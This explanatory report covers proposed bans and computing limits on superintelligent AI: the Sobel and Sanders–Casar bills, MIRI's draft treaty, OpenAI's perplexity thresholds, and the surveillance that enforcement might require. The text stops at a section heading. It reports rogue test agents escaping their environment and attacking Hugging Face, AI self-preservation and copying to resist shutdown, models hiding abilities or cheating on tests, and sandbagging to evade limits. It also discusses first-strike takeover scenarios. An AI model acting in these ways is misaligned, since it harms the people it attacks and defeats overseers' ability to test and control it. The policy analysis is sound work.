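# Limits on building more powerful AI when several actors have it, and the surveillance such limits could require

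## Why forbid stronger AI, and why that raises the question of surveillance

A capability limit forbids anyone to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a stated level of power. Lawmakers in two countries proposed such limits in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders put forward legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Alex Sobel MP introduced a British bill on 8 September that would ban it at home and require the government to champion an international ban, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit, ControlAI, campaigns for such laws. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked both efforts to fears that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.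 A ban in one country does little about that danger if developers elsewhere carry on, so each proposal depends on some way of knowing what those developers are doing.

### What developers build, and with what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the proposed bans use the word in this technical sense. President Trump has lately used it for AI in general, a usage that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* distinguishes from the technical one. Writers call a world unipolar if one actor controls the most powerful AI and can dictate to everyone else, and multipolar if several states or firms control AI of comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

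Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, in which computers process vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. The result is a file that anyone who has it can run, which means using it to answer questions or carry out tasks. They can also run many copies at once. Training and running both need specialised AI chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres.

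The size of a training run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The real figure would be lower, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A lawmaker can therefore set a limit in FLOP, and an inspector who knows which chips a developer used and when can estimate whether the developer exceeded it.

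Where that line falls matters more if AI can speed up the building of better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, far more than running a copy of it. If the finished model were as good at AI research as the best few people in a laboratory, its owner could run enough copies in parallel to match hundreds of thousands of additional researchers. Bengio reports that some experts expect AGI to lead to superintelligence within a few months to a few years. That remains a conjecture, but part of the process is under way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, though writing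 code on request still falls short of deciding what research to do.

### The fear of losing control

The most common reason for wanting a ban is that people might be unable to control a superintelligent system. Bengio argues that an AI pursuing almost any long-term goal will do better if it keeps running, so it can develop a drive for self-preservation that nobody asked for. A superintelligence with that drive could copy itself across the internet and work against the people trying to switch it off, and he knew of no highly reliable technique for designing an AI that is guaranteed safe. He also cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers, of whom between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey is good evidence that specialists are worried but poor evidence of the size of the risk, since nobody has a track record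 in forecasting such an event.

An attack in July 2026 brought this fear into ordinary politics. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and that some 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. The models had been running with reduced safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

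FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reported that dozens of campaign groups and academics told Congress the incident was "a historic inflection point", and that members of both parties cited it in support of their bills. But senators split at a hearing on 30 September over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. In early December, AP still found no consensus in Congress on the core of a federal law, although 64% of Americans polled in September thought AI was developing "too fast".

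The incident is a weaker argument for a capability limit than the reaction to it suggests. OpenAI already had the models, so only a limit set below their level would have prevented the attack, and better isolation of the tests might have prevented it without one. The incident does show that a leading developer can go about a week without noticing what its own systems are doing on its own machines.

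### If AI obeys its owners

Suppose that engineers solve the control problem, and that AI does what its owners tell it to do. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that this would leave a second danger in place. (Alignment is the field's word for making an AI pursue the goals that people intend.)

Herd starts by arguing that the first AGIs will probably take orders from whoever built them. One reason is that people who run AGI projects like power and somewhat prefer their own values to those of humanity at large. The other is that a system that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values of its own.

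The first owner could then try to stop everyone else from building an AGI, a move known as a pivotal act. But Herd expects AI to improve fairly gradually, and an AGI only somewhat better than people would have to use conventional means, sabotaging rival projects and then setting up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try, in which case AGI would spread.

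Each new owner of an AGI is one more person or government that could tell it to hide, improve itself and strike first. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody attacked. In most real rivalries, the players meet again and can punish a betrayal. But Herd thinks the first attacker with an AGI would probably win for good, so the others could not punish it later, and the number of players keeps growing.

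If each of *n* owners has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which rises with *n*. The table starts with a hypothetical *p* of 1% and then changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | 5 owners | 50 owners |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 1% each, over one year | about 5% | about 39% |
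| The same, over ten years | about 39% | about 99% |
| One shared cause sets off every owner or none, over one year | 1% | 1% |
| Each owner's risk doubles to 2% once there are 50, over one year | – | about 64% |
| Each owner's risk falls to 0.1% once there are 50, over one year | – | about 5% |

The figures in the first two rows depend heavily on the assumption that each owner's risk is independent of the others'. A single international crisis might tempt every owner to attack in the same year, or all the owners might run copies of one model with the same flaw. Catastrophes would then be concentrated in fewer years, so the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower than the formula gives, down to 1% in the extreme case.

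A larger uncertainty is whether the 1% risk per owner stays constant as the number of owners grows. Herd's reasoning suggests that it rises, because each additional rival gives owners another reason to strike first. If owners deter one another, it falls, and fifty owners may be no more dangerous than five. The arithmetic does not support limiting the number of owners if the risk per owner falls about as fast as their number grows.

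Where that condition holds, the existing owners have a strong reason to keep others out and little to gain from restraining themselves. If one of fifty owners gave up AGI altogether, the yearly total would fall by less than one percentage point. Herd thinks that people could survive with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, "but not indefinitely", and the ten-year figure for five owners implies the same. The closest precedent he gives is the nuclear standoff, which has so far held with nine participants. After discussion with readers, he came to expect that the first owners will attempt a pivotal act. He hopes for the mildest version, in which they declare a global moratorium, share the benefits of their AI widely to persuade other governments to join, and use that AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute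 (MIRI), a research non-profit, has drafted an agreement that would impose a halt before anyone reaches that point.

Much of this depends on the claim that the first attacker wins. Herd quotes the writer Eli Tyre, who says this would require a way of fighting that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds those conditions very plausible, but they are guesses about weapons that nobody has built. Herd says he knows of good arguments against the scenario being inevitable.

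### Why several powers might be safer than one

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses a simple model to work out which of two AIs would win a conflict. One AI has a head start, called the lag. The leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the lag plus the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. With a lag of 15 days, the follower is ready on day 25 and survives. With a lag of 60 days, the attack arrives before the follower has started its defence. The model leaves out bargaining and assumes that a finished defence always holds, so it can't be used for forecasting, but it shows that close rivals can be safer from one another than distant ones.

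Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many superintelligences. They suppose that each new one has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system comes to dominate, there is only a 10% chance that it shares those values. If many coexist, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people can form coalitions with them, as small states do with larger ones. They make an exception for lasting conflict among the systems, in which people could die as bystanders.

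The superintelligences in the thought experiment pursue their own goals, whereas Herd's obey their owners, so it is not a direct answer to his argument. The equivalent for obedient AI would be a coalition of decent owners who hold off a vicious one. Both the thought experiment and Herd's argument also depend on the systems being independent. If every developer uses similar training methods, all the systems may share one defect, and having many is then no better than having one. The response to the July attack is a small example of how having several suppliers can help a defender. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with a Chinese open-source model because leading American models refused to process the data, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

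*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, argues that a single controller would be dangerous. Such a body could permanently impose its values on everyone. The chance to control it would attract ruthless people, and one successful theft or deception would compromise the whole arrangement. The essay's strongest argument is that a pivotal act meant to end the danger of a first strike might provoke one, because several states already have weapons that can destroy civilisation and could attack first if they believed one project was about to take over.

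The essay grants that a multipolar world also has serious risks, including the spread of AI-assisted biological weapons and constant attempts at takeover. It concludes only that a world with many powers might be the lesser evil and deserves more study. It lists the risks on each side without estimating them, and it gives no examples to support its claim that history favours multipolar institutions.

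Others object to a ban because of the benefits it would prevent. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, points out that the same AI that could help design a deadly virus could help develop the vaccine. Slowing AI down might therefore remove tools people need against pandemics or climate change. Miotti answers that his draft bill would stop only superintelligence and leave AI for defence and commerce untouched. That depends on whether a law can separate superintelligence from other AI, and the people who expect the most from advanced AI tend to expect it from the most general and capable systems.

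Bengio takes the fears of concentrated power and runaway AI equally seriously, and warns that addressing one while neglecting the other could be a monumental mistake. He suggests a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries under multilateral control, which would keep power dispersed without leaving every AI owner free to act alone. The network would still need a way to stop anyone who built powerful AI outside it.

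### What it would take to check everyone

If every other developer stops at a worldwide limit, a secret project that goes past it also gains a lead that lasts until somebody notices. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a long lead lets an attacker win. Complying would therefore make honest parties more vulnerable, so they have good reason to refuse such a rule unless they can check for themselves that others are keeping it. Bengio, writing around the end of 2024, thought there was no reliable way to check compliance with an AI treaty.

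Enforcing limits on AI might require watching only a few very large data centres, but if a dangerous system needed far fewer chips, or if a stolen file were enough, inspectors would have to watch many more places and eventually people. Herd considers the extreme case, universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and the people who direct them. He hopes encryption might preserve some privacy but does not know whether it can, and he concedes that otherwise this is "not a nice outcome". The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to a similar idea through his vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns dangerous technologies in general.

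If nobody checks compliance with a limit on stronger AI, a single undetected violator could defeat it. An authority able to find every violator in every country would need access to laboratories, machines and perhaps private lives on a scale no government has had. Whoever ran it could use that access for other purposes, including the kind of domination the limit was supposed to prevent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes almost the same arrangement, a central authority that keeps order through "stringent surveillance and enforcement", as the unipolar extreme to be avoided.

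## Choosing what the rule forbids

To enforce a capability limit, an official has to decide whether a particular AI system, or a plan for one, exceeds it. Nobody has yet built a system that everyone would call superintelligent, so rule writers must describe what they are forbidding in advance. Some define it by the harm it could do, and others by its general properties, its score on a measurement or the resources used to build it. The definition also determines what inspectors would have to watch, which might be finished models, training runs, chips or researchers.

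### Power over human authorities

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating an AI that could seriously damage British security because of its capability "to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to the legal publisher Mondaq (2026). The ban would apply whatever technique the AI used, so a developer could not escape it by inventing a new kind of AI.

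However, a system's power over the authorities also depends on the authorities themselves. A program that could paralyse the police's computers today might be harmless once the police had repaired them. A tool that can only hack could meet the definition, while a far more intelligent system might not if its owner convinced a court that it was safely isolated.

Testers can prove that a system has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. If it doesn't, they have proved much less, because it may have recognised the test and hidden the ability. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has researched models that cheat by going outside their task or breaking its rules, according to Mondaq. More capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. In the worst case, the damage a system did would be officials' first evidence that it had crossed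 the line.

The bill would guard against this by having the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that someone could use to develop superintelligence. Chips and data fit that description, and so does much else in ordinary computing. The extent of the monitoring would depend largely on how ministers used the power.

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. It also rejected a separate proposal from members of the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down data centres and AI systems, arguing that blocking access in Britain would not stop people developing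 or misusing AI elsewhere.

The Commons had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill was unlikely to get much further without government backing. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs did not debate Sobel's bill on 13 November.

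### The American bill and its list of traits

In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, combine a definition based on harm with one based on ability. They count a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. They also count any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

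The word "match" would extend the ban to AGI, which in the usual sense is an AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. But when Sanders announced the bill on 3 September, his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described systems that "surpass human intelligence", and the AP report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) used "exceeds".

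The bill that the sponsors introduced later that month also covers AI short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that it lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. These precursors are abilities of the AI itself, unlike those in Sobel's bill, which are ingredients. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers.

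Schlangen points out that the bill's sponsors said in September that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw today's leading models. A court might read the statute more narrowly than the sponsors do, and it would have some evidence to weigh. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is a matter of opinion.

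The uncertainty matters because the penalties are heavy. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason notes that criminal liability extends to reckless violations. A developer who trained a new model despite suspecting it might have one of the traits could therefore be committing a crime, even if nobody meant to produce the trait.

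A bill described in Landes (2026), *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor leading systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until the department had rules and a review process in place.

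After the November midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the Senate and House versions were still in committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto a new version. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. Its drafters would first have to define that term, which the present bill uses once without defining.

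### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

A ban on any single trait would cover a lot of useful software. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, would instead forbid a combination of traits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence". Autonomy is the ability to pursue goals without step-by-step direction, generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it performs them.

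Aguirre argues that people can keep an AI system as a tool if it is strong in only one or two of three respects, which are intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly skilled at one task and doesn't pursue goals on its own. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives, and a chatbot may know about almost everything but acts only when prompted. A system that is strong in all three respects could take over whole jobs and eventually institutions, and would be the hardest kind to control.

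Unlike Sobel's definition, this one doesn't cover a specialised hacking tool but does cover a general-purpose agent that has never shown any harmful ability. It therefore targets loss of control better than misuse, since a person with bad intentions may need only a narrow tool.

Autonomy is the weak point because developers can easily add it. A short program can feed a chatbot's answers back to it, let it use a computer and tell it to continue until the job is done. This makes the system autonomous without changing the file that contains the model. Sanders and Casar's clause about systems that someone could easily modify would close this gap, but only by treating the chatbot as if it were already an agent.

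All three properties are also matters of degree. Testers can measure how long a task an AI finishes unaided, but regulators would have to choose how many hours count as "highly autonomous", because no experiment can settle that. Leading developers already sell general models that work as agents, so the choice determines whether the ban covers products people use today. Aguirre supplements his definition with a cap on computation, which inspectors can count.

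### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI wants a measured threshold that moves over time. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, so on their view the limits would still be needed after alignment was solved.

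They suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that its developers kept out of its training. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*_*N*, then

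log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*) / *N*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose that a text has four tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. These multiply to 0.01, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.01)/4, or about 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2. The model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 has a log-perplexity of about 0.80 and a perplexity of about 2.2. Lower is better, so a limit would forbid going *below* a certain number.

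Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models. The table's two middle columns are conversions that assume natural logarithms, as in the formula above.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
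| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Very different abilities appear within a narrow range of scores, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which ability comes next. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. A regulator who set the limit at 0.70 would be choosing that number because it is just beyond what developers have seen.

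Perplexity has two advantages over tests of finished models. Developers can track it during training, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. It also reflects better training methods, as well as more computation. Pachocki thinks AI might produce a burst of discoveries about how to train models as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. Such discoveries would make models stronger without more computation, and the models' perplexity would fall. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity a better basis for pacing than computation alone, for similar reasons.

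Regulators would have trouble applying one number to several companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, and TechCrunch pointed out that outsiders cannot verify the results, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the size of a model's vocabulary alone can lower its perplexity.

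If a model's log probabilities for a 400-byte passage add up to −80, its log-perplexity depends on how the software splits the passage into tokens. With 100 tokens it is 0.80. With 125 smaller tokens it is 0.64, low enough to break a limit of 0.70, and with 80 larger ones it is 1.00, worse than GPT-3.5. The model predicts the text equally well in all three cases. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead, which gives about 0.29 bits per byte in every case.

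Microsoft has shown that companies can compare scores if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, using the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For a general rule, someone would have to choose text that was equally fair to every company. A developer whose model had seen little computer code would do badly on OpenAI's test even if the model were excellent at everything else.

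A limit would also give developers a reason to do badly on the test deliberately. They could leave out training data that resembled the test, or use a setting that flattened the model's probabilities during the inspection and turn it off afterwards. To catch this, inspectors would need access to the model and the software running it, and a test text that they kept secret from the developer.

Even if developers reported perplexity honestly, the scores would miss much of what makes a model powerful. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to reason through problems and use tools, and Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost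 three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

Text is also inherently unpredictable to some degree, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, and nobody knows what the minimum is. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements in log-perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. If he is right, equally spaced thresholds would allow increasingly large gains in ability between one threshold and the next.

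Perplexity also doesn't provide the comparison with people that Altman and Brockman want, because nobody judges a person's intelligence by how well she guesses the next token in OpenAI's code. Other tests would have to establish how far a model had surpassed people, and they would face the same problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Perplexity could still give an early warning that a new base model deserved close examination.

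Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI does want permission to pass the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

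### Computation and research

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, limits what goes into making an AI system rather than judging the finished system. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation and monitor runs between that limit and a lower threshold. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using existing AI.

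A limit on computation alone would weaken every time researchers found a more efficient method. If a new technique needed only a tenth of the computation, a developer at the limit could build what had previously taken ten times as much. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or would make the agreement harder to verify. Research on training large models across scattered small computers, for example, could make verification harder.

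This design would stop some harmless projects, because a large training run breaks the limit whatever its purpose. It could also miss a dangerous system trained with little computing power. But inspectors would not have to decide how intelligent or dangerous a model was, and they could refuse permission before anyone built it. The research ban has no comparable measure. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but to find forbidden research they would need to know what particular people were working on.

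Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but acknowledge that advances in AI could undermine it and that the political will does not yet exist.

### Halting or pacing

A rule must also specify what happens when developers reach the limit. A halt requires them to stop until certain conditions are met, which might take decades. Pacing lets them continue, but they must slow down or prove at each step that they have adequate safeguards. MIRI proposes a halt, while OpenAI's successive thresholds are a form of pacing. Sanders and Casar combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on lesser systems.

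Pacing has attracted support from people who build AI. Constantin lists "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies, among the forerunners of OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

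The same month, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination over the speed of progress, and international cooperation. TechCrunch, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), wrote that his plan included "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Altman agreed with him. On 30 November, Amodei went on to ask for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

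OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. These steps show that a leading developer can stop for a while and survive commercially. They are weak evidence that companies would keep to a lasting limit, since each company was free to choose when to slow down and when to resume. thezvi reports that Anthropic's share sale prospectus contains a caveat that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

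Andrea Miotti of ControlAI replied to the advocates of pacing that slowing down does not remove the danger. Suppose that a developer who built the first superintelligence today would have a 20% chance of losing control of it. If progress slows by half, the system arrives in four years instead of two, but the chance is still 20% unless something else improves in the meantime. Now suppose that each year of safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The risk falls to about 11% after two years and about 6% after four, which is still a large chance of catastrophe. Slowing helps to the extent that researchers can make progress on safety without more powerful models to study, and nobody knows how far they can.

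A halt avoids that risk for as long as it holds, but it is harder to maintain. Chips and methods may keep improving while honest developers are stopped, so a secret violator could gain a larger advantage each year. Pacing lets honest developers advance, which keeps that advantage smaller and gives them less reason to leave the agreement. But pacing requires someone to judge at every threshold whether a company's safeguards are good enough, while the company waits to recover an enormous investment. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting their standards would require "some degree of judgment".

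### Six rules applied to one model

Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 × 10^24 operations, then trains it further to break into computers and run machine-learning experiments. The resulting model can do either for several days without supervision, but it is worse than a competent professional at most other office work. Its base model scores 0.88 on OpenAI's test text, and regulators have set a first perplexity limit of 0.70.

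| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill (harm) | Disputed | It depends on whether the model could put British authorities out of action |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on precursors (traits) | Forbidden | It can automate AI research and hack into computers |
| Sanders and Casar's pause (inputs) | Allowed | The run is below 10^25 operations |
| Aguirre's combination (properties) | Allowed | The model is skilled and autonomous but not general |
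| Perplexity limit (measured capability) | Allowed | 0.88 has not reached 0.70 |
| MIRI's draft (inputs) | Forbidden | The run is above the draft's limit of 10^24 operations |

The American bill forbids this model under a clause about what a model can do, but exempts it from the pause under a clause about how much computation went into it. The perplexity limit permits the model because it scores the base model, and the company added the dangerous skills after pretraining. If the company then spent another month teaching the model law, medicine and management, it would have all three of Aguirre's properties and he would forbid it, but the base model's score would still be 0.88.

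Officials would also reach these verdicts at different times. An inspector who knew the company's chips and schedule could tell before training began that the run would exceed MIRI's limit. Officials could measure perplexity once training was under way. Testers could not measure autonomy or skill at hacking until the company had a working model, and by then someone might have copied the file. Only the rules about computation could therefore reliably prevent the model from being built, and only if the limit were low enough, since this run uses more than 10^24 operations but less than 10^25.

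## Setting a computing limit and keeping it current

An inspector who knows a developer's chips and schedule can calculate the size of a planned training run:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a run achieves in practice. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Sixteen H100s would take about five years. An inspector who doubts a developer's figures can check them against the size of the model and of its training data, since computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two.

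A developer who wants to go far past such a limit in a reasonable time needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, would rather limit what an AI system can do. But nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training, so they limit computation as a proxy.

Rule writers also have to define what counts as an operation. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years instead of five if they used 8-bit numbers and ran at 50% utilisation. Their draft counts the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats.

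### The thresholds in two draft treaties

MIRI's draft sets four numbers. It measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

| What someone wants to do | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| Train a model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Submit the code and data first, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
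| Train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. They set the threshold for the ban slightly below the computation used to train strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They expect models below that threshold to be safe with the training methods of 2025, and want to leave some room for the methods to improve. Hobbyists are unlikely to reach 10^22 FLOP by accident, and models trained with that much computation have so far seemed harmless. Inspectors who examine the runs between the two thresholds could also notice if developers were training more capable models with the same computation.

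The separate limit on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the files for many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those files, but it could forbid them to modify the models heavily.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

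Their figures suggest one reason why. They calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At that speed, somebody with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could take a powerful model that its developer had released and reach the limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in 73 days. The two-year wait protects only against someone who trains a model from scratch.

ControlAI's Andrea Miotti proposed the same ceiling two years before MIRI. The draft in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. It is stricter than MIRI's because it would ban possessing or using a system above the ceiling, as well as building one, which would outlaw many models in use today. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that would exempt training runs that use 16-bit arithmetic,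 which are common.

Miotti expected the thresholds to fall as methods improved, and wanted governments to review them at least once a year. MIRI chose 10^24 again in 2025, but by then it was a looser limit because developers had learned to build better models with that much computation.

### How fast a fixed limit weakens

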